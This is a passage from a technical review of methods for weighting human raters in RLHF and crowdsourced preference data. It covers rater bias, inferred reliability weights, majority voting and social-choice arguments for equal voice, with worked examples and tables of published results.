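A rater's judgment can also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could make raters prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of judgments come from affected raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

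Hiring more annotators under the same conditions wouldn't reduce this shift. It would also provide less information than the numbers suggest, because people who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting prompts may err together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, which divides the number of raters by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

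Training can then enlarge the shift. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score gap. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, the trained model's odds of giving the comforting answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Inferred weights could make this worse. If most annotators are under the same strain, the fitted scores will include the resulting shift in their judgments, and a rested annotator who judges normally will get a lower β. If only a few are affected, their β will fall, which will also reduce the weight of the good judgments they made earlier in the day.

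This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet measured the effect in preference data. A developer with timestamps and annotator identities could check whether preferences drift during a session, after accounting for changes in the prompts.

### Preferences and mistakes both explain behaviour

Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a reward, which is what they want, and a planner, which is how they turn that into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward can explain them if the planner is chosen to match.

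For example, all of the following explain any behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing in particular and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that correctly describes a person's wants and biases can also compute what the person will do. A few extra lines can turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so these are never much more complex than the true one. They argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is usually more complex, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind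 of decision. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't even show whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

The Boltzmann model avoids most of this problem by assuming a planner in advance. It assumes that everyone shares one reward and that people differ only in a single number, β. That assumption matters a lot in the example with the five annotators, where a model with one reward treats two of them as random clickers, while a model with two rewards, one for length and one for accuracy, predicts every choice correctly. A developer who compared the two models would discover that the minority's choices weren't random, but still couldn't tell from the choices which reward to train on.

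Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions". These are assumptions, not drawn from observing behaviour, about what people want or what counts as a mistake. They note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### How wrong can the model of the rater be?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, however, because this person departs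 from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data.

Hong and colleagues then prove a more reassuring result, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that an option never becomes less attractive as its reward rises. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate can't make them switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

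where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues also tested this on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

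This guarantee helps little in the example with the five annotators, because the model there is more than slightly wrong. It predicts even odds for choices that two people make with certainty, a divergence of about 0.69 per choice. The guarantee also wouldn't cover estimating scores and β jointly, since Shejole and colleagues point out that this problem is not concave.

### Known biases can be informative

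A bias does less harm if the algorithm accounts for it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating these people as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour. But when the algorithm accounted for the bias, it could often learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person.

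In one test, a simulated driver merges between two cars, and the algorithm must infer which of four rewards the driver has. A driver who plans far ahead merges in almost the same way under all four, so the algorithm learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake instead. Watching this driver gives the algorithm about as much information as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

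Something similar applies to comparisons of answers. A rater who never makes mistakes always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or much better, so their choices reveal only the order. A rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99% of the time when it is 5, so many such choices also reveal the size of the gap if the model describes the rater's noise correctly.

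Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias was often enough, even if the algorithm assumed the wrong strength for it. Their evidence comes entirely from simulations, mostly of very small artificial environments. Developers also rarely know which biases each annotator has.

### Extra assumptions and test questions

A developer who suspects a particular bias can include it in the model. Shejole and colleagues describe two methods that do this. FactorBT treats each choice as coming partly from the shared reward and partly from features that should be irrelevant, such as which answer appeared on the left. BARP models each rater's bias for or against particular groups of items.

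In the five-annotator example, a developer could specify in FactorBT that length is irrelevant. The method could then attribute the three raters' choices to length and learn the reward from the other two. But if the developer declared accuracy irrelevant, the method would learn to reward length and fit the data equally well. Choosing which feature to declare irrelevant is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

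Test questions can supply the same information, especially if the developer chooses them with the suspected bias in mind. On ordinary pairs, the three raters who favour length are right half the time, just like random clickers. On pairs where the longer answer is less accurate, they are always wrong, while the two accurate raters are always right. A random clicker has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting all ten of ten such questions right.

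The known answers should also stay in the fit. If the developer uses them only to set the starting values of β, later rounds can undo the correction. For example, when raters follow their own criterion 90% of the time, the likelihood rises as the fit moves from accuracy back towards length, because three raters still outnumber two.

### Changing β when a bias is likely

Instead of correcting a rater's β, a developer can lower β for individual comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, the comparison gets

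β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. The judge looks at the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids a common mistake on a tricky question keeps their full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated preferences that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, which covers 29 kinds of bias, the original language model answered correctly 42% of the time. Training with the adjusted β raised this to 68%, while training with a fixed β lowered it to about 2%. The choice of fixed value made little difference, as we would expect, since changing it mainly rescales the scores.

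The 2% result also shows a risk of weighting raters equally. A quarter of the training preferences favoured the correct answer, but the trained model almost never gave it, because reinforcement learning favours whichever answer scores higher. In the five-annotator example, the developer sees a 60–40 split under equal weights, but a model trained on those scores could still learn to prefer length nearly every time.

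The method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing.

The method still needs some known answers. Horter and colleagues used them to choose θ and k. They also labeled 20 examples of each bias to find cases where the larger dataset's judge was systematically backwards. They have not yet tested the method on preferences from real annotators, whose biases may be harder to recognise than the ones their questions were written to provoke.

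Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so for biases that psychologists have studied for decades, such as judging it more likely that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is a mistake whatever the person values. Preferring blunt answers to gentle ones is a matter of taste, and a judge that lowered β for that preference would replace the annotator's taste with its own.

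## Do inferred weights beat equal weights on human feedback?

Inferred weights usually beat equal weights in tests on human comparisons with known answers. The gain can be as small as 0.2 percentage points when the raters have already been screened, but it becomes large when many raters click at random or systematically pick the worse option. Equal weights do better when all raters are at least somewhat reliable and each makes only a few comparisons.

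### How much there is to gain

A short calculation shows why the make-up of the crowd matters so much. Suppose each rater makes the same number of comparisons, all between items with similar scores. In the Boltzmann model, each choice then leans towards the better item in proportion to the rater's β, while the random part of the choice is about equally large for everyone. If rater i gets weight wᵢ, the signal in the weighted tally is proportional to the sum of wᵢβᵢ, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the sum of wᵢ². The squared signal is largest relative to the noise when each weight equals β. Dividing the result for equal weights by this maximum gives

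efficiency of equal weights = (average β)² / (average of β²)

An efficiency of 75% means that perfectly weighted votes would match equal votes with 75% as many comparisons. In this table, reliable raters have β = 1, random clickers have β = 0 and reversed raters have β = −1.

| Crowd | Efficiency of equal weights |
|---|---|
| β spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 | 92% |
| β spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 75% |
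| 25% random clickers, the rest reliable | 75% |
| 44% random clickers, the rest reliable | 56% |
| 25% reversed raters, the rest reliable | 25% |
| 44% reversed raters, the rest reliable | about 1% |
| β spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0% |

Reversed raters do far more damage than random clickers because each of their votes cancels a good one. The table overstates what a developer can gain, because it assumes perfect weights. If a dataset already has many comparisons per item, a gain equivalent to a third more comparisons may barely change the ranking.

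### Ages and reading levels

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM, their algorithm for estimating scores and β together, on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. Each method used the comparisons to give each photograph or passage a score. Accuracy is the share of pairs that these scores rank correctly, based on the people's real ages or the passages' standard reading levels.

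| Method | Ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Bradley-Terry) | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| Jin and colleagues' version of the same model | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |

On the age data, BoRaEM removed only about 1% of the errors that equal weights made, possibly because there was little left that weights could fix. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who did badly on test questions about photographs with large age gaps, which is a good way to catch random clickers and reversed raters. Each photograph also appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, so much of the random error would have averaged out under equal weights. Many of the remaining errors probably concern people who look older or younger than they are. Nearly everyone makes those mistakes, so weighting workers differently can't correct them.

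The gain was larger on the reading data, where BoRaEM removed about 5% of the errors and Crowd-BT about 6%. The original study doesn't describe how it handled spammers, so this crowd may have contained more of them. Crowd-BT's 0.4-point lead over BoRaEM could mean that raters made careless mistakes on easy pairs, but a lead that small on one small dataset is weak evidence.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the age data, up to 44% of the enlarged crowd. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Equal weighting became much less accurate as the share of spammers grew, while BoRaEM and Jin's version held up best. In effect, the experiment put back the kinds of worker that the test questions had removed. It suggests that inferred weights can provide much of the benefit of screening when there hasn't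 been any, but add little after good screening.

### Few comparisons per worker

Equal weights were more accurate than inferred weights in some of Shejole and colleagues' simulations. In one set, 500 simulated workers compared 100 items, and β was spread evenly from 0 to 1, so nobody's judgments were reversed. The total number of comparisons ranged from 2,000 to 100,000, or 4 to 200 per worker. Equal weights were more accurate than BoRaEM, Jin's version and Crowd-BT when there were few comparisons, but less accurate when there were many.

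The reason is the error in estimating the weights. If a worker makes four comparisons, each with a score gap of 1, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 1, while the true values in this crowd have a standard deviation of only 0.29. The error falls to that level after about 50 comparisons per worker.

BoRaEM's built-in shrinkage pulls β towards zero instead of towards the group average, so it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one worker agrees with the current scores on all four comparisons and another agrees on three. Their first estimates of β are about 2 and 1 without shrinkage and about 1 and 0.5 with it, so the first worker still gets twice the weight of the second because of a single choice. Shrinkage towards the group average would bring the two weights closer together.

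The reading data don't fit this pattern neatly, since weights helped there with only about 19 comparisons per worker. But that figure is an average, and if a few workers made most of the comparisons, their β would be easy to estimate. An unscreened crowd may also vary more than the simulated one did.

When Shejole and colleagues spread β evenly from −1 to 1, the weighted methods clearly beat equal weighting, even as the number of comparisons grew. Such a crowd is close to the worst case for equal weights, because the good and reversed votes nearly cancel. It should also be hard for inferred weights, because there is no way to tell from the choices which half of an evenly split crowd is reversed. The weighted methods probably succeeded because the simulated crowds happened to lean towards good workers.

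### Majority votes on separate questions

Much crowdsourced work asks separate questions with fixed options, such as whether a tweet is positive or negative. The equal-weight method is then a majority vote. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, compared it with several ways of inferring annotators' ability on six datasets with expert answers. Their own models come from educational testing. In the simplest, the probability of a correct answer is

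1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone with an ability of 1 has only a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 3. The model therefore allows for questions that most people get wrong, whereas in the Boltzmann model a hard question only moves a good rater's accuracy closer to 50%. The algorithm starts with the majority-vote answers, then alternates between estimating the annotators' abilities and updating the answers.

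These models gave more consistent results across the six datasets than most of the alternatives, but they weren't always the best. Wullschleger and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the individual annotators' labels, which could improve F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with majority votes. No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

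Majority voting is hard to beat when many fairly good people answer every question. If 15 people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 99.6% of the time. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's method and similar models with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The evidence may be more mixed, because *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) cites one of those studies, by Paun and colleagues, as support for models that estimate each annotator separately and shrink the estimates towards the group.

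Inferred weights can save work even when they barely improve accuracy, because they help show when to stop asking annotators. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's accuracy from agreement with the others. For each question, its algorithm asks two annotators first and adds more until the combined answer reaches a chosen confidence level. Suppose there are four options and both annotators have an estimated accuracy of 80%. If they agree, the confidence is 98% and the algorithm can stop. If they disagree, the confidence in each answer is 46% and the algorithm asks another annotator.

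One test used 291 tweets about the weather, each labeled by 13 to 20 crowd workers. A majority vote of all the workers was right 87.3% of the time. A fixed panel of 12 workers per tweet reached 88%, and so did the adaptive method with an average of six workers per tweet. Both used inferred weights, so the adaptive method needed fewer workers because it asked fewer people about easy tweets.

On another of their datasets, 700 music clips with one to seven labels each, the majority vote was right 70.1% of the time, while the average annotator was right 73.3% of the time. That average counts every annotator once, however many clips they labeled. The busiest annotators, who have the most influence when every vote has equal weight, may therefore have been worse than the rest.

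### Training language models

Chatbot comparisons rarely have known correct answers, so researchers usually judge a weighting method by the model trained on its labels. Huang and colleagues compared their method, RGPO, with the same training on labels from equally weighted votes. They used the helpfulness ratings in MultiPref (10,461 pairs) and in part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs). They trained two small open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO.

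The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, after correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers. The test questions come from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

| Data and training method | Llama 3, equal votes | Llama 3, RGPO | Qwen 2.5, equal votes | Qwen 2.5, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
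| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

Huang and colleagues also report uncorrected win rates and results on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions. RGPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and the improvement was statistically significant in 15.

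Ten of those 15 were with SimPO, which was unstable on these data. On HelpSteer2, SimPO with equal votes reduced Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% before training to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than before training. The largest gains therefore come partly from reducing the harm done by unstable training. With DPO and IPO, RGPO improved the length-corrected win rate by 1.5 points on average.

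### What produced RGPO's gain?

RGPO estimates new labels from the annotators' error tables, discarding likely ties, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Huang and colleagues tested these two changes separately, using DPO to train Llama 3 on MultiPref. They also tried a simpler alternative, which keeps the equal-vote labels but removes the pairs annotators said they were least confident about.

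| Version | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, weighted by agreement | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Equal votes, least confident pairs removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| New labels, no weighting by agreement | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting by agreement alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from the new labels. But the new labels also turned many more pairs into ties, leaving 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177, so some of the gain could come from dropping contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing which raters are reliable.

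The confidence filter only partly rules this out. It did almost as well as the new labels alone on Arena-Hard, but worse on AlpacaEval 2. It also removed pairs based on annotators' stated confidence, and confident annotators can still disagree. A closer test would weight all votes equally and drop the most evenly split pairs until 7,424 remained.

The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that knowing the annotators mattered much. RGPO used only list positions there, not real identities, yet with DPO it improved the length-corrected win rate by 3.0 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 and 1.1 points on MultiPref, where the identities were real. The gains may therefore have little to do with who the annotators were. Shuffling the identities in MultiPref and training again would test this directly.

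The scores of MultiPref annotators with very few labels are unreliable. This should have had a limited effect on the trained model, since these annotators contributed few votes, but a developer shouldn't use their scores to decide whom to dismiss.

The results also depend on how Huang and colleagues turned agreement scores into weights. When they used the raw score as the weight, without the formula that keeps every weight above one half, the length-corrected win rate was 35.5%, no better than with equal votes. Four other formulas gave between 36.4% and 38.3%, and they adopted the one with the highest rate. If they chose it because of these results, the reported gain is somewhat too high.

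A related method has produced similar gains. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how often each annotator's label is correct, as Crowd-BT does, and combine this with the opinion of the model in training. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time, but the model gives their choice only a 10% probability. The probability that the label is correct is then

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

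Training then gives the label 31% weight as stated and 69% weight reversed. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points, and Cao and colleagues also report clear gains on MultiPref. But the model's estimate can overturn a good annotator's label as well as a bad one's, so the gains don't show how much the annotators' reliability contributed.

Both papers use an automatic judge to compare answers, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the weighted labels were closer to what the annotators or the public would have wanted.

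### Rescaling raters

Inferred weights assume that raters differ in reliability, but they may also use the rating scale differently. Raj's method, PEBS, corrects for this without changing anyone's weight. It takes a reward model trained on everyone's choices and fits a line for each rater:

predicted rating = a × reward + b

A rater who generally gives high ratings has a large b, and one who spreads ratings widely has a large a. The method then shrinks each person's a and b towards the group average, more strongly for people with few ratings.

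Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, who rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and measured the typical (root-mean-square) error on ratings left out of the fit. Fitting one line for everyone gave an error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.73, and shrinking those lines reduced it to 23.33. Most of the total 8.6% reduction came from fitting people separately.

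Accuracy on pairs, the share of cases in which the model predicts which of two answers a person prefers, was 68.34% both before and after. It couldn't change for raters whose line has a positive slope, because such a line never changes the order of two answers. For example, if two answers have rewards of 1.4 and 1.0, a rater with slope a = 10 and intercept b = 50 should rate them 64 and 60, and one with a = 25 and b = 30 should rate them 65 and 55. Both prefer the first answer. Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and just one of the 1,394 raters had one. Choosing the best of several answers for a person also gives the same result.

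Most of the improvement came from learning that some people give higher ratings than others. Adjusting only b, which captures this difference, reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only a reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from b appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards at random, so it doesn't depend on whether a rater can recognise a good answer.

More accurate rating predictions can still matter if a later step uses the size of the gap between two answers' ratings or averages ratings from different people. But they do little to help a developer decide whose choices to trust.

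In one experiment, Raj relabeled PRISM's training pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new language models on the new labels. Accuracy on pairs from other participants rose by 9 to 13 points. Rescaling can't reorder two answers from the same rater, so this gain must come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's ranking, unless the size of the reward gaps also affected which pairs the procedure used.

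With about three ratings per person, PEBS's shrunken lines predicted worse than a single line for everyone. They predicted better than the single line from five ratings onwards, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match it. PEBS improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. Shrinkage changes the lines of people with few ratings the most, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters. On MultiPref, whose annotators choose between ordered categories instead of giving a number, the error fell by only 0.5%.

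### Random and reversed experts

Inferred weights beat equal weights most clearly with simulated experts. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from comparisons of the robots' movements. Their method learns a reward and a trust value for each expert, which works like β and can be negative. They compared it with PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all experts equally. No two experts judged the same pair, so the reward model had to link their judgments.

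In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts always preferred the worse movement. With equal weights, the robot almost never succeeded. With learned trust values, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. When the fourth expert answered at random, equal weights also produced a robot that could do the task, and the gap between the two methods was smaller. These results match the efficiency calculation, where one reversed expert in four reduces the efficiency of equal weights to 25% and one random expert reduces it to 75%.

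An expert who is consistently wrong can be more useful than one who answers at random, because the method can reverse the wrong answers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average reward was 263 with two reliable experts and three random ones. Replacing one random expert with a consistently wrong one raised it to 533. The advantage disappeared with 3,000 comparisons.

All of this requires more reliable experts than reversed ones. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 simulations of each of these groups:

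| Group of four experts | Right direction, rewards start at zero | Right direction, rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the rewards start at zero, the first update is in effect an equal vote, so the majority sets the direction. Later updates raise the trust placed in experts who agree with that direction and lower or reverse the trust placed in the others. If the rewards start large and random, the method may begin by trusting whichever experts happen to agree with them. With ten experts and rewards starting at zero, the direction was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and close to half the time when the numbers were equal.

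Few annotators are likely to resemble these reversed experts, who always want the exact opposite of what the developer wants. The nearest real case is probably someone who misread which end of the scale means "better". When the simulated expert reversed only some of its answers, the method mostly ignored that expert instead of flipping the answers back. But a person who reliably disagrees with the majority about values could look just like a reversed expert, and the method would then count their votes as support for the opposite of what they want.

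### Conditions and winners

| Conditions | Better method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screened raters, many comparisons per item | Inferred weights, by 0.2 points | Shejole and colleagues, ages |
| Possibly unscreened raters, about 19 comparisons each | Inferred weights, by 1.5 to 2 points | Shejole and colleagues, reading difficulty |
| No reversed raters, few comparisons each | Equal weights | Shejole and colleagues, simulations |
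| Many random raters, or a minority of reversed ones | Inferred weights, often by a lot | Shejole and colleagues; Hosseini and colleagues |
| More reversed raters than reliable ones | Neither | Hosseini and colleagues, simulations |
| 10 to 20 fairly good raters per question | Majority vote | Earlier studies cited in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* |
| Language models trained on chatbot comparisons | Inferred weights, usually by 0 to 3 points, but filtering may explain part of it | Huang and colleagues |
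| Raters who use the scale differently | Rescaling predicts ratings better but leaves choices unchanged | Raj |

### Track records and inferred weights on the same raters

No study appears to have weighted the same human raters both by their record on test questions and by reliability inferred from their choices, then compared the accuracy of the combined judgments.

Wullschleger and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of weights. They estimated each annotator's ability with and without the correct answers, and the two estimates were highly correlated on most of the six datasets. Agreement among annotators can therefore substitute reasonably well for a track record, at least on questions that have right answers. But they didn't test which estimates produce more accurate labels when used as weights. They also had the answers to every question, while a developer might have only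 20 test questions per person.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) applies both kinds of method to the same raters, but the raters are machine classifiers. It includes a vote weighted by each classifier's accuracy on labeled examples, and Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no labels. It aims to measure how good the classifiers are, so it doesn't settle which weights would give the best combined answers from people.

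A researcher could test this directly with the age comparisons that Shejole and colleagues used, since the true ages are public. The researcher could score each worker on 20 comparisons, infer β from all of that worker's choices without using the ages, and see which weights order a separate set of photographs more accurately. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 50 scored comparisons would show how long a track record must be to beat agreement with the crowd.

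## How should weights be set for human feedback that trains AI?

Accuracy can justify a weight only if the question has a right answer, so a developer first needs to know which questions do. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred one model's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to another's, Jacob Zuma. Ramaphosa was president at the time, so this choice could count towards the participant's track record.

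Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked near-identical versions of the question "Does God exist?" Nobody can score their ratings for accuracy, so doubling one person's weight only gives that person twice the say in how the model answers.

Many comparisons involve both accuracy and style. The answer that named Ramaphosa also included a warning that political positions change and advice to check recent sources, which some people find helpful and others tiresome. A developer can ask about accuracy and style in separate questions and use performance weights only for accuracy. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sketches a more general version. People would justify their rankings by how well each answer satisfies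 a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle separately, and then to combine the ratings.

Software can often check answers in code and mathematics without a vote, but these tasks are still useful for testing raters. A rater can judge which of two programs is correct before anyone runs them, and whether the rater was right then goes on their record.

### The case for equal voice

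Conitzer and colleagues want developers to draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. One of its standard requirements is anonymity, which means that the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. This rules out giving some voters more weight than others. Conitzer and colleagues expect that consulting a wide range of people would make AI systems fairer, more widely accepted, and more accurate on factual questions, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

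They don't insist on anonymity for AI feedback, though. Some evaluators are more experienced, and some influence each other, so their votes aren't fully independent. Both are good reasons to weight votes unequally on factual questions, but weaker reasons on questions of value, where experience matters mostly because it brings knowledge of consequences. For example, a nurse may know how frightened patients react to blunt advice. The developer could give the nurse a larger vote, or instead show everyone the nurse's explanation and then count the votes equally.

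People can also have a claim to more say when an answer affects them more. If a chatbot answers questions about disability benefits, giving everyone on a general panel an equal vote leaves the decision mostly to people with little at stake. Weighting raters by their accuracy on factual questions would be a poor substitute for weighting them by their stake, because it would give people who do well on those questions more influence over everyone's values.

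Weights can correct an unbalanced panel without scoring anyone's accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 raters come from a group that makes up half of a chatbot's users. Weights of 0.71 for each of them and 1.67 for each of the other 30 give both groups equal influence. This adds some noise, making the weighted panel about as precise as an equally weighted panel of 84 people.

Even if every vote counts equally, the result depends on the voting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three answers:

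| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, puts B first.

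Reward models contain a voting rule too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores if there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can take any score. In the example, C would come first if the developer compares every pair equally often. If the developer instead takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, the ranking depends on how many pairs each answer wins. Here A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie.

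Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change which answer wins a Borda count. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B, so A wins. The developer then adds a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A now gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who cares about equal influence therefore has to watch which answers raters see, as well as whose votes count.

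### Who the raters are

PRISM shows how much the choice of raters can matter. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries. The researchers matched samples of at least 300 people each in the UK and the US to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

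Participants first described themselves and said what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held six conversations: two about any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

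Participants agreed much more about the importance of accuracy than about the importance of alignment with values. On a 100-point scale, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers between 86 and 89 on average. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The models' rankings also varied with who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Small samples and different topics could partly explain these shifts. Even random samples of 100 people often differed on which of the top ten models was best.

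Kirk and colleagues then repeatedly drew small groups, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the wider population rated lower. In the US data, groups of 100 white participants chose models that did at least as well for the population overall as those chosen by representative groups, but worse for non-white participants. An average can therefore improve while a minority is worse off. When choosing from a set of four models, participants picked even the most popular one less than half the time.

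These group differences don't justify basing reliability weights on demographics. Raj tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants, including age, education and political orientation, explained how they used the rating scale. Only gender had a clear effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how high people's ratings generally were. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistently people rated harmful requests.

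### How many test questions a weight needs

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on average, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The shrinkage formula given earlier shows how far to move from the group average towards an annotator's own test score. The variance of true accuracy is 0.05² = 0.0025, and luck adds a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/n on n test questions, so

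k = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.16/n) = n / (n + 64)

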